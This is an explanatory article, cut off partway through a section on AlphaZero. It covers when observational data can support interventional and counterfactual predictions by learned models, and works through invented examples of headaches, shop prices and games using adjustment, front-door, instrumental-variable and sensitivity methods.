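# When observational data supports what-if predictions by learned models

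## What a what-if question asks, and why a good fit can leave it open

A what-if prediction is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, under an action that nobody took. Doctors, shopkeepers and engineers make such predictions constantly, and increasingly they use learned models. These are programs, usually neural networks, whose parameters come from training on past records. Most of those records are observational data, meaning that the people or systems being observed chose the actions themselves, for reasons the records may omit. A hospital's files show which patients took a drug and what happened to them, but not what would have happened to the same patients without it. Causal inference is the field that studies how to infer the consequences of actions from such records. It requires assumptions that analyzing associations alone does not, as Wang, Richardson and Robins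 (2025) note in *Causal Inference*.

### Three questions about a headache

A question about association concerns what goes with what, such as how many people who took aspirin for a headache felt better two hours later. Anyone with enough records can answer it by counting. An interventional question concerns the result of an action, such as how likely relief is if someone with a headache takes an aspirin now. A counterfactual question concerns one event that has already happened, with the action changed and all else the same. For example, if Anna took an aspirin at noon and her headache had gone by two, would it have gone without the aspirin?

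The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranged these questions in a hierarchy of three levels, which he labelled seeing, doing and imagining. An answer at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. Each level has its own notation. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among the cases in which x occurred. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set X to x from outside, averaged over everything unknown. A counterfactual expression carries two courses of events at once: P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually occurred. (Even a perfect experiment measures averages, and may leave Anna's case open.)

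An invented example shows how far seeing and doing can differ. Suppose the records cover 100 mild and 100 severe headaches, and people took aspirin for 20 of the mild ones and 80 of the severe ones. Aspirin raises the chance of relief from 80% to 90% in a mild headache and from 20% to 40% in a severe one. Of the 100 treated headaches, 50 then go away (18 mild, 32 severe). Of the 100 untreated headaches, 68 go away (64 mild, 4 severe). P(relief | aspirin) is therefore 0.50 and P(relief | no aspirin) is 0.68, which makes aspirin look harmful. Yet if everyone took aspirin, 130 of the 200 headaches would go away, and if nobody did, 100 would. So P(relief | do(aspirin)) is 0.65 and P(relief | do(no aspirin)) is 0.50.

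Severity makes the comparison misleading because it affects both whether people take the tablet and whether they recover. A common cause of the action and the outcome is called a confounder. An analyst can compare people whose illness was equally severe if the records include severity. Without that information, the analyst cannot work out the right figures from 0.50 and 0.68.

Confounding can also make a bad treatment look good. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a hypothetical drug for a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. Resistant patients tend to show a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe the drug. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. If everybody got the drug, 25% would survive; if nobody did, 40% would. The doctors are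 choosing rather well, because the drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest, and most of the patients they treat are resistant. A model that learned only that treated patients survive more often would recommend the drug for everybody, although fewer would then survive than if nobody got it.

### Structural causal models and identification

Computing figures like these requires a description of the system that covers actions as well as observations. The standard one is the structural causal model. It consists of observed variables, hidden variables determined by factors outside the model, a probability distribution over the hidden variables, and one equation for each observed variable. Each equation gives its variable's value as a function of the variable's direct causes and hidden inputs. The equation is a mechanism, meaning that it describes how the variable responds to its causes,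 no matter who or what sets them. The headache model has three equations. Severity depends only on hidden inputs, aspirin-taking depends on severity and hidden inputs, and relief depends on severity, aspirin-taking and hidden inputs.

We can use the equations to answer all three kinds of question. For association, we draw the hidden inputs at random, run the equations and tabulate the results. For an intervention do(x), we replace the equation for X with the constant x, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. In the headache model, this removes the link from severity to aspirin, and so removes the confounding. For a counterfactual, we keep only the hidden inputs compatible with what happened and run the altered equations on those.

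Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference between observing and setting a value with dice. Someone rolls two dice and records only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference must be 0. If the person instead writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, that is do(X = 2). This doesn't affect the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

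In practice, hardly anyone has the equations. People have a question, some data and some assumptions about the system. The question is *identified* if every structural causal model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data gives the same answer to it. Bareinboim (2025) depicts the procedure as an engine that takes in the question, the assumptions and the data, and outputs whether the answer can be computed from them. To show that a question is not identified, one only needs to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and reproduce the data but give different answers.

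### Two coins

Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. In half of the records both are 0, and in the other half both are 1. Here are two systems that generate exactly these records.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for X | X is a fair coin | X copies a hidden fair coin |
| Equation for Y | Y copies X | Y copies the same hidden coin |
| P(X=0, Y=0) and P(X=1, Y=1) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 1 | 1 |
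| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the rule for interventions: in both models, we replace the equation for X with the constant 1. In model A, Y still copies X, so Y is 1. In model B, Y still copies the hidden coin, which this change doesn't affect, so Y is 1 half the time. A system in which Y is the coin and X copies Y would produce the same records, and there too Y would be 1 with probability 0.5 after we set X to 1. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes the general point that, without causal assumptions, the same correlation could come from X causing Y, Y causing X, or a common cause of both.

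Two lamps in a window always go on and off together. The first may power the second, or one hidden switch may control both. Someone watching from the street can predict the second lamp perfectly from the first, but even a year of watching won't reveal the wiring. Reaching in and turning on the first lamp at random moments would soon reveal it. If a hidden switch controls both lamps and is on half the time, the chance of finding the second lamp on in all of ten such trials is only 1 in 1,024.

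The absence of a correlation is also an unreliable guide to what an intervention would do. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, X is a treatment, Y is recovery, and all four combinations are equally common in the records, so treatment and recovery are statistically independent. These records fit a system in which the treatment does nothing, but they also fit one in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4. In the second system, the treatment would cure a quarter of the patients, but none of them receive it, so the records don't show its effect.

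### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that examples like these are the normal case. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem covers systems with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. For a given true system, a higher level of the hierarchy is said to collapse to a lower one if every structural causal model over the same observed variables that agrees with the system on all statements of the lower level also agrees with it on all statements of the higher level. If interventions collapsed to associations, one could find the effect of any action by fitting any such model to the records and reading off the effect.

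According to the theorem, the set of systems for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. The measure is Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions, over a suitable encoding of structural causal models (models that agree on every counterfactual statement count as one). A line drawn on a square has measure zero because it has no area, even though it contains infinitely many points, and a dart thrown at random has probability zero of hitting it exactly. The informal statement that the hierarchy "almost never" collapses means that the probability of a collapse is zero for a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution.

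The step from observation to intervention matters most for models trained on records, and there the result has no exceptions. For every system, there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects. The two small examples above contain the idea of the proof. If the variables in the true system depend on one another, we can build a second system in which a single hidden variable sets all of them, as in model B, so that acting on one has no effect on another. If they do not depend on one another, we can add a dependence that never shows in the records, as with the patients who never got their cure. The step from interventions to counterfactuals does have exceptions, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives fully deterministic systems as a simple example. For that step, a sceptic could object with some force that real systems are not drawn at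 random and that the ones we care about might be among the exceptions.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) notes that the theorem shows only that *some* questions at the higher level cannot be answered from the lower one. Particular questions may still be answerable, and where the data do not determine a single number, they often rule out many. The theorem also does not give the size of the error in any real case.

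### The same limit for neural networks

Neural networks can approximate practically any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined whether a sufficiently large network, trained on enough records, would end up containing the true mechanisms. They defined a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are feedforward networks and whose hidden inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their first theorem shows that, for any structural causal model, some neural causal model can reproduce all of its observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions.

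Their second result is that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still holds for these networks. The proof starts from the original theorem, which gives a rival to the true system that fits the records but gets some effect wrong. Since networks can represent any structural causal model, some network represents this rival, just as some network represents the true system.

Xia and colleagues worked through an invented study of diet and blood pressure. In its records, 37.5% of people on a high-vegetable diet have high blood pressure, compared with about 70% of the others. They built four networks by hand that all reproduce the joint frequencies exactly. The table gives the probability of high blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables and if everyone ate few. The paper reports the first probability, and the second follows from the same equations.

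| | What the equations assume | High blood pressure, do(many vegetables) | High blood pressure, do(few vegetables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | Diet acts on blood pressure; a hidden factor affects both | 0.469 | 0.656 |
| Network 1 | No hidden common cause | 0.375 | 0.696 |
| Network 2 | Blood pressure affects diet | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Network 3 | Hidden common cause, chosen to make the first figure as high as possible | 0.648 | 0.305 |
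| Network 4 | Hidden common cause, chosen to make the first figure as low as possible | 0.211 | 0.305 |

A researcher who happened to train network 1 would recommend vegetables and overstate their benefit. With network 2, the same researcher would find no effect, and with network 3, would warn the public against eating vegetables. All four networks fit the records perfectly. The records do confine the first figure to between 0.211 and 0.648, but that range is wide enough to allow all of these conclusions.

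More data would not help, because the estimated frequencies in this example are already exact. A test on held-out records from the same population would give the four networks identical scores. A larger network could still represent all four. A cleverer training objective also fails, as Pearl argued, if it optimises a property of the observed data, because interventional quantities cannot be inferred from passive observation "regardless of how big the data". In 2023 he revised his wider view, that learning machines could not answer what-if questions, in light of language models. Coarser variables would not help either, since *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a corresponding theorem for models that describe the system in terms of groups of variables or values.

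Simulations by Xia and colleagues show the same thing with trained networks. They generated between 1,000 and 1,000,000 records from systems with four different causal structures and trained an ordinary generative model on them, taking its P(y | x) as the effect of x. With more records, the model matched the observational distribution more closely, but its estimate of the effect did not approach the truth except in the one structure where P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) coincide. For the other three structures, they deliberately chose systems in which association and effect differ, so the experiment is not evidence of how often the gap is large in practice. It does show that an improving fit is not a sign that the gap is closing.

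### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns data without further assumptions, but almost everyone who has data also knows something about the system, if only which events came first. The practical question is therefore which assumptions or other information they add to the data, and how good the grounds for them are.

Suppose a doctor confirms that diet affects blood pressure, that blood pressure does not affect diet, and that some hidden factor may affect both. These assumptions rule out network 2 but leave networks 1, 3 and 4, and the effect is still not identified. Now suppose that the records also include sodium intake, that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium, and that the hidden factor has no influence on sodium except through diet. Xia and colleagues show that every network that satisfies these assumptions and fits the enlarged records gives the same correct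 answer, 0.469. This holds even though the hidden factor is not recorded and the networks' equations may differ from those of the true system.

They also turned the definition of identification into a training procedure. They trained one network to fit the records while making the estimated effect as high as possible, and another to fit them while making it as low as possible, with both bound by the same causal assumptions. The effect is identified exactly when the two estimates match. In tests on eight small structures, the gap between the estimates shrank towards zero in the four where the effect was identifiable and stayed open in the four where it was not. The procedure checks whether the assumptions are strong enough to identify the effect, but not whether they are true, so two networks that share a false assumption may produce the same wrong estimate.

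Other information can replace assumptions about structure. If the mechanisms are known, as Bareinboim and colleagues remark of Newtonian physics, one can compute the effect of an action by simulating them. Records of experiments already contain information about interventions. Without either, the prediction depends on assumptions that the records may be unable to test. Pearl gives the simplest case, with an action, an outcome and one measured variable that affects both. The effect is identified if we assume that there is no other common cause, but no pattern in the data could contradict that assumption, so the estimate depends on it entirely. In the coin example, assuming that nothing hidden drives both X and Y selects model A and an effect of 1. The records fit this assumption perfectly, and they would fit it just as well if it were false. Support for it has to come from someone who has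 seen the wiring or has turned on the first lamp by hand.

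## Deriving the effect of an action from logged data

In a newspaper column, Pearl imagines a drugstore that entrusts its pricing to a learning program called Charlie. Charlie finds no correlation in the store's records between past changes in the price of toothpaste and the volume sold, and recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies have all fallen. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had no reason to go elsewhere until Charlie's increase. If the manager had made a few exceptions and someone had recorded the competitors' prices, an analyst could have predicted the drop from the records.

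### From the question to an estimate

The analyst starts by naming the action, its alternative and the outcome. "The effect of price" is too vague to estimate. A usable question is how likely good toothpaste sales are on a day when the shop charges a high price rather than a low one, whatever competitors charge. Medical researchers do this by describing the randomised trial they would have liked to run. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist from 2025, under which researchers should state who would be eligible, which treatments they would compare, how they would assign them, when follow-up would start and end, and how they would measure the outcome.

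Skipping this step causes errors unrelated to hidden causes. Suppose a study counts everyone who ever filled a prescription as treated, and measures survival from diagnosis. Patients have to live long enough to fill the prescription, so even an inert drug will appear to prolong life. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias caused by the study's design.

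The analyst then finds out how the logged actions were chosen. If the manager had tossed a coin every morning to set the price, high-price and low-price days would otherwise differ only by chance, and simply comparing them would give an interventional prediction. A log also supports such predictions if a program set the prices and the log contains either all the program's inputs or the probability with which it chose each price. The predictions then cover any price the program had some chance of choosing in the circumstances.

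If people chose the actions for their own reasons, the analyst has to draw a diagram of the assumed causes, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The shop's diagram has arrows from competitors' prices to the shop's price, from competitors' prices to sales, and from the shop's price to sales. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no such direct effect. This diagram assumes that the shop's price and sales have no other common cause, and that the shop's price does not affect competitors' prices. The analyst then uses the diagram to check whether the effect can be expressed using only quantities in the log. If it can, the last step is to estimate it. Pearl (2019) notes in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that neural networks are most useful at this step, because they are good at estimating statistical relationships from sparse data.

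### The shop in numbers

The invented log below covers 1,000 days at a shop like Pearl's. Competitors' prices are high (Z = 1) half the time. The old manager charges a high price with probability 0.9 when competitors' prices are high and 0.1 when they are low.

| | High-price days | of which good sales | Low-price days | of which good sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors' prices high | 450 | 315 (0.7) | 50 | 45 (0.9) |
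| Competitors' prices low | 50 | 10 (0.2) | 450 | 270 (0.6) |
| All days | 500 | 325 (0.65) | 500 | 315 (0.63) |

In each row above the bottom one, a high price makes good sales less likely. Charlie looked only at the bottom row, where price seems hardly to matter. High-price days do well overall because competitors' prices were also high on 90% of them.

To predict what would happen if the shop always charged the high price, we need the results for the ordinary mix of days. This is what the adjustment formula computes:

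P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

For the high price, the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. For the low price, it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Raising the price therefore lowers the chance of good sales by 30 percentage points. The raw comparison uses the same four success rates but weights them by P(z | x), whose values are 0.9 and 0.1, instead of by P(z).

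If the log contains the manager's probabilities, the analyst can get the same answer by weighting each good day by one over the probability of the price charged that day, so that rare choices count for more. For the high price, this gives 315/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 450 good days out of 1,000, or 0.45 again. The calculation doesn't use the competitors' prices, so it would work even if they were deleted from the log.

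### When minimising prediction error is enough

With enough data, a network trained in the ordinary way to predict sales from the shop's price and the competitors' prices will learn the four success rates in the table, because those rates minimise its error. Setting the shop's price to high on every day and averaging the network's predictions over all days gives the adjustment formula. Ordinary training therefore learns the average effect of an action if two conditions hold. There must be no unrecorded confounding, meaning that the inputs, all fixed before the action, account for every common cause of the action and the outcome. There must also be overlap, meaning that every action asked about occurs in the data in every relevant circumstance.

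Now suppose nobody recorded the competitors' prices. A network trained on the remaining data will predict 0.65 for a high price and 0.63 for a low one. In the log, 325 of the 500 high-price days went well, but there is no record of how the 500 low-price days would have gone at a high price. Anywhere from none to all of them might have gone well, so the data alone place the share of all 1,000 days that would have gone well at a high price between 0.325 and 0.825. By the same reasoning, the share at a low price lies between 0.315 and 0.815, so the effect of a high price is between −0.49 and +0.51.

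*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains how the economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. He split the unknown average into an observed part and an unobserved part, then set the unobserved part to its extreme values. The resulting bounds are half as wide as the range that was possible without the data, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes them as often uninteresting in practice because they tend to include zero. They always include zero when the action and the outcome each have two possible values.

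Failures of overlap are harder to notice because no column is missing from the log. Suppose the log records competitors' prices, but the manager never charged a high price when those prices were low. The true success rate in that case, 0.2, can't then be estimated from the log. Any value from 0 to 1 fits the data, so adjustment can only place the overall success rate at a high price between 0.35 and 0.85. A network will still return a single number for the missing case, which depends on how it extrapolates. If it extrapolates using the drop of 20 percentage points that a high price causes when competitors are expensive, it will fill in 0.4 and predict 0.55 overall, when the truth is 0.45. Its error on held-out days from the same log won't reveal this, since those days don't include the missing case either.

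*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how well reviewers would match papers under a different assignment rule, using the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence. Where the old rule left no data on a pairing, the study can fill in first the lowest and then the highest rating on the questionnaire, and report the resulting range with an allowance for sampling error.

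It is hard to have both overlap and no hidden confounding. Each column added to a log makes it more plausible that no common cause is missing, but it also makes the action easier to predict, and a perfectly predictable action has no overlap. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) studies strict overlap, in which the probability of each action stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. In several cases with very many variables, strict overlap requires the groups that received different actions to have nearly the same average on most of the variables, and real groups often don't. For example, if a pricing program always charges the same price in the same circumstances and the log contains all its inputs, there is no hidden confounding, but there is also no overlap.

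### Choosing what to adjust for

Giving a model every available column lowers prediction error but can badly distort its estimate of an action's effect. For example, the amount of toothpaste left on the shelf at closing time predicts the day's sales almost perfectly. A model that includes it will estimate that price has almost no effect on sales, because price affects the remaining stock through its effect on sales.

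The diagram shows which columns to use. Two variables can be associated through any path of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed blocks the path that runs through it. A variable at which two arrows on a path meet, called a collider, already blocks that path, and holding the collider or one of its consequences fixed opens it. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses on which the bell rang, a tail on one coin guarantees a head on the other.

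The back-door criterion follows from these facts. A set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it contains no consequences of the action and blocks every path that starts with an arrow pointing into the action. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, apply the criterion to the effect of a college degree on earnings. Family background affects both, so they adjust for it. Occupation is unsuitable because it depends on the degree and, in their diagram, shares unrecorded causes with earnings. Comparing graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation would therefore create an association between degrees and earnings that the degree does not cause. They also show that several sets may be suitable, in which case an analyst can avoid collecting the most expensive variable.

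The same reasoning applies to who gets into the log. Police records contain only the people whom officers decided to stop. If ethnicity affects that decision, comparing how the police treated them may misrepresent racial bias. Hünermund and Bareinboim add the selection process to the diagram as a variable. If the outcome directly affects whether a case enters the log, as when the shop keeps receipts only from good days, researchers cannot recover the effect without further assumptions about the form of the relationships.

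### The front-door formula

Sometimes the log omits the confounder but records the step through which the action works, as in the example of diet, sodium and blood pressure. Suppose that the shop's manager orders a high or low price each morning, and the staff put that price on the shelf on 80% of days and the other price on 20%. The order affects customers only through the shelf price. Nobody has recorded competitors' prices, which still influence the manager and the customers but don't affect the staff's mistakes. In this log, sales are good on 69% of days with a high-price order and 55% of days with a low-price order.

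The front-door formula combines two adjustments, with M standing for the label:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>m</sub> P(m | x) Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The inner sum gives the effect of the label. When the label is high, sales are good on 65% of the days when the manager ordered a high price and 25% of the days when he ordered a low one. He orders each price half the time, so a high label gives good sales with probability 0.45. For a low label, the rates are 87% and 63%, which average to 0.75. These match the figures we obtained earlier from the competitors' prices, although this log does not include those prices. The manager's order can replace the missing column because the competitors' prices can be associated with the label only through the order. The outer sum then accounts for the staff's mistakes. An order for a high price gives good sales with probability 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.75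 = 0.51, and an order for a low price gives 0.69, so ordering a high price makes good sales less likely, the opposite of what the raw comparison showed.

The method works only if staff sometimes make mistakes, because without them the log would contain no cases from which to calculate the 25% and 87% rates. It also assumes that the order affects sales only through the label, that nothing hidden affects both the order and the label, and that nothing hidden affects both the label and sales except through the order. If staff refused to put up a high price when competitors' prices were low, but otherwise behaved as before, the formula would predict 0.54 for an order to charge the high price. The true figure would be 0.67, and no number in the log would look unusual.

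Few researchers seem to use it. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) found that almost all the studies it reviewed relied on the back-door criterion.

### Instrumental variables

An instrument is something that affects the action, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose a wholesaler, on randomly chosen days, sends the manager a letter recommending a high price. The manager ignores it when competitors' prices are low, but when they are high, the letter raises his probability of charging a high price from 0.5 to 0.9. Nobody records the competitors' prices. The log shows a high price on 50% of days with a letter and 30% of days without one. Sales were good on 64% of days with a letter and 68% of days without one.

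The letter changed the price on 20% of days, which lowered the rate of good sales by 4 percentage points. Dividing −0.04 by 0.20 gives an effect of −0.20 for each day on which the price changed. This is correct for those days, all of which had expensive competitors, but the average effect over all days is −0.30. Econometricians call the −0.20 figure a local average treatment effect, and call the cases in which the action follows the instrument *compliers*. An owner who wants to know what a permanently high price would do needs the average over all days, which the instrument alone doesn't give.

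Estimating even the local effect requires assuming that the manager never does the opposite of what the letter recommends. Econometricians call cases where this would happen *defiers*. Hünermund and Bareinboim point out that without such restrictions, an instrument does not determine a single value for the effect. The assumption that the letter affects sales only through the price is just as important. If the letter also reminded the staff to tidy the display, and this raised the rate of good sales by 4 points, good sales would be equally common on days with and without a letter. The analyst would conclude that price has no effect. Because we divide by 0.20, each point of side effect shifts the estimate by five points.

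Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, examined a case with 229,435 observations, based on an earlier experiment that sent randomly chosen American voters messages urging them to vote. The strongest message warned that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. Other researchers later used the messages as an instrument to find out whether voting once makes people more likely to vote again. Among the people whom the messages brought to the polls, the estimated increase is 12.4 percentage points. This assumes that there are no defiers, people who would have voted but stayed at home because of the message, and that the messages affected later voting only by changing whether people voted the first time. Duarte then allowed for a few defiers, who might have been annoyed by the message. If they make up 1.01% of the population,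 the data no longer determine whether the effect is positive. The same is true if the message had a lasting effect of its own on 1.01% of the population. Such small percentages matter, even in a large sample, because the estimate depends entirely on how much the messages changed turnout in the later election, which on Duarte's figures was only about one percentage point.

### The three rules of do-calculus

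Adjustment and the front-door formula are special cases of Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). The aim is to reach an expression without do(·). In the rules below, X, Y, A and W are sets of variables, and "separated" means that X and W together block every path between A and Y in the altered diagram.

1. *Drop an observation.* P(y | do(x), a, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if A and Y are separated once we delete the arrows into X.
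2. *Replace an action with an observation.* P(y | do(x), do(a), w) = P(y | do(x), a, w), if they are separated once we delete the arrows into X and out of A.
3. *Drop an action.* P(y | do(x), do(a), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if they are separated once we delete the arrows into X and into A. (Members of A that are causes of W, in the diagram without arrows into X, keep their incoming arrows.)

For the shop with the competitors' prices recorded, ordinary probability gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). The shop's price doesn't influence its competitors' prices, so rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). If we delete the arrow from price to sales, the only remaining path between them runs through the competitors' prices, and holding those fixed blocks it. Rule 2 therefore turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z), which gives the adjustment formula. The front-door formula takes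 a few more steps. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) goes through them and describes such derivations as by no means obvious.

Pearl conjectured that the three rules were sufficient, and *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that they are. Whenever a diagram allows the effect to be computed from observational data, some sequence of these rules leads to the formula. Algorithms can search for that sequence, so nobody has to find it by hand. If they find no formula, none exists for that diagram, and the analyst must look for other data or make stronger assumptions, such as linear relationships. Like the paired networks described earlier, the algorithms do not check whether the diagram is true.

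The difficult part is choosing the right diagram and design from a description of a real study, and language models now attempt this too. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions about real studies. The model named the right general strategy in 81.0% of cases, but its full specification of variables and target quantity was correct in only 37.9%. The test requires every item to match a reference answer, so some of the failures may be minor. However, an analysis with the right strategy but the wrong comparison group can still be badly off. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) stress in *CausalVerify* that working code doesn't show that a model's analysis is correct. Their benchmark compares the number the executed analysis produces with a reference estimate from the same data.

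### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who doubts that the log contains every confounder, but finds the no-assumption bounds too wide, can look for assumptions in between. In the example of the original shop log without the column for competitors' prices, someone who knew the old manager might be confident that he charged high prices on days that were, if anything, better for sales at either price. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses this assumption, called monotone treatment selection. It makes the raw difference an upper limit, so the range for the effect of a high price shrinks from between −0.49 and +0.51 to between −0.49 and +0.02, which almost rules out that raising the price helps.

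Alternatively, the analyst might limit how much the hidden factor can matter. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) has the analyst set the lowest and highest values that the probability of the outcome could take, whatever the action and the hidden factor. For the shop, limits of 0.2 and 0.9 put the effect between −0.34 and +0.36. Limits of 0 and 1 give Manski's bounds. In all such methods, the range is guaranteed to contain the true effect only if the assumed limits are correct, as *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) states explicitly.

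Duarte's approach calculates what share of the population would have to violate an assumption before the sign of the effect became uncertain. In one of his examples, a survey of 13,229 people about the 2016 Brexit referendum, respondents with an undergraduate degree were 10.3 percentage points less likely to support leaving the European Union than those whose education ended with A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. This difference is the effect of education if there is no confounding, but with unlimited confounding the effect could be anywhere from −56.8 to +43.2 points. The sign stays negative if confounding affects less than about 6.5% of the population (5.75%, allowing for sampling error). Region, family and friends plausibly influence both education and politics for a far larger share of people than that, so the survey looks like weak support for a causal claim. However, the calculation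 allows for the worst possible confounding within that small group, and the actual confounding is probably less severe.

It is best to choose the method and the plausible limits before seeing the estimate, as *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (2023) recommends, because it's easy to convince oneself that the limits that save a result are reasonable. The same guide suggests negative controls, which are comparisons whose true effect is known to be zero. For example, today's toothpaste price can't affect yesterday's sales, so if the adjusted analysis finds such an effect, the model is missing something that drives both. A log may also have several faults at once, such as hidden confounding and badly measured outcomes. In simulations, *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) found that correcting for one bias at a time could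 leave large errors, while correcting for all of them together came close to the truth if the analyst had described them correctly.

### Learning the diagram from data

So far the diagram has come from people who know the shop. Causal discovery means trying to learn it from the data instead. If a diagram implies that two variables are independent once a third is fixed, but the data show that they aren't, the diagram is wrong. A search program can test many diagrams this way and keep those that the data do not contradict.

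The search succeeds in the example of the coins and the bell. The coins are independent overall but dependent among tosses on which the bell rang. If there are no hidden common causes, only a diagram in which both coins affect the bell explains this pattern naturally. If one coin influenced the other through the bell, or the bell influenced both coins, the coins would typically be associated overall and independent once the bell's state was fixed. Those two alternatives can't be told apart from each other because they produce the same pattern. The search also depends on the assumption that an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow, when it could also come from two influences that cancel out.

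A search of this kind cannot determine the causal order of the three variables in the shop's log. Every pair is associated, and remains so when the third variable is held fixed, so every ordering fits the records perfectly. But the correct prediction depends on the ordering. If the competitors copy the shop's prices, and not the other way round, raising the price will make them raise theirs too. In that case the correct prediction is the raw figures of 0.65 and 0.63, not the adjusted ones.

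Further assumptions can sometimes settle the direction. Pearl describes a method for linear relationships whose random disturbances do not follow a bell curve. If X causes Y, then Y is a sum of independent contributions, and sums tend to look more like a bell curve than their parts, so the shapes of the two distributions indicate which variable is the cause. Another method uses sudden local changes in the environment, which act much like experiments. If a new tax raises one competitor's prices overnight and the shop's price follows, the log contains evidence of direction that years of ordinary trading would not supply. Pearl notes that in favourable cases a search rules out enough diagrams that the analyst can estimate the effect directly from those that remain. Otherwise the analyst can compute the effect under each remaining diagram and report the range. Recording the hour of every price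 change would help the shop more than any of these methods.

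## Using known rules: games and programs

The shop's analyst had to work out from a log how customers respond to a price. In chess, the rules specify how each move changes the board. They are the board's mechanisms, so anyone who knows them can compute the result of any legal move without a log, even if no record contains that move.

### A pile of five counters

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose we have a log of 1,000 games against an opponent who moves at random. The first player always opened by taking one counter, played as well as possible after that, and won about 750 games. The log has no games in which the first player opened by taking two, so overlap fails, and any win rate from 0 to 100% for that opening fits the data.

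The rules settle the question if we work backwards from the smallest pile. The table assumes that both players make the best moves available.

| Counters left | Take one | Take two | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins | not allowed | wins |
| 2 | leaves 1, loses | wins | wins |
| 3 | leaves 2, loses | leaves 1, loses | loses |
| 4 | leaves 3, wins | leaves 2, loses | wins |
| 5 | leaves 4, loses | leaves 3, wins | wins |

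Taking two from five leaves three, and whatever the opponent does next, the first player can take all the remaining counters. So this opening wins even against a perfect opponent. Taking one leaves four, and the opponent can then win by taking one. The first player's 75% success rate in the log came from the opponent's mistakes.

The rules determine what each move does to the counters, but not which moves the opponent chooses. The 75% also depends on those choices, and it would fall to zero against someone who always chose well. Working backwards avoids this problem by assuming the best reply every time. It finds results that a player can guarantee, but to predict the win rate of a weaker move we would still need to know how the opponent plays.

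A computer can analyse every position of a small game in this way. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, according to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026). Chess has far too many, so a chess program has to stop calculating at some point and estimate who is winning, and the rules don't provide that estimate.

### How AlphaZero combines rules with learning

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learns the estimate by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its developers gave it the rules, which it uses to find the legal moves, compute the position after each one, recognise the end of a game and score it. They also chose a network architecture suited to a grid and set a maximum game length,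 but supplied no human games or strategic advice.

For a position s, AlphaZero's neural network outputs move probabilities p and a value v, which estimates the game's result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's parameters start out random, so its early estimates are useless.

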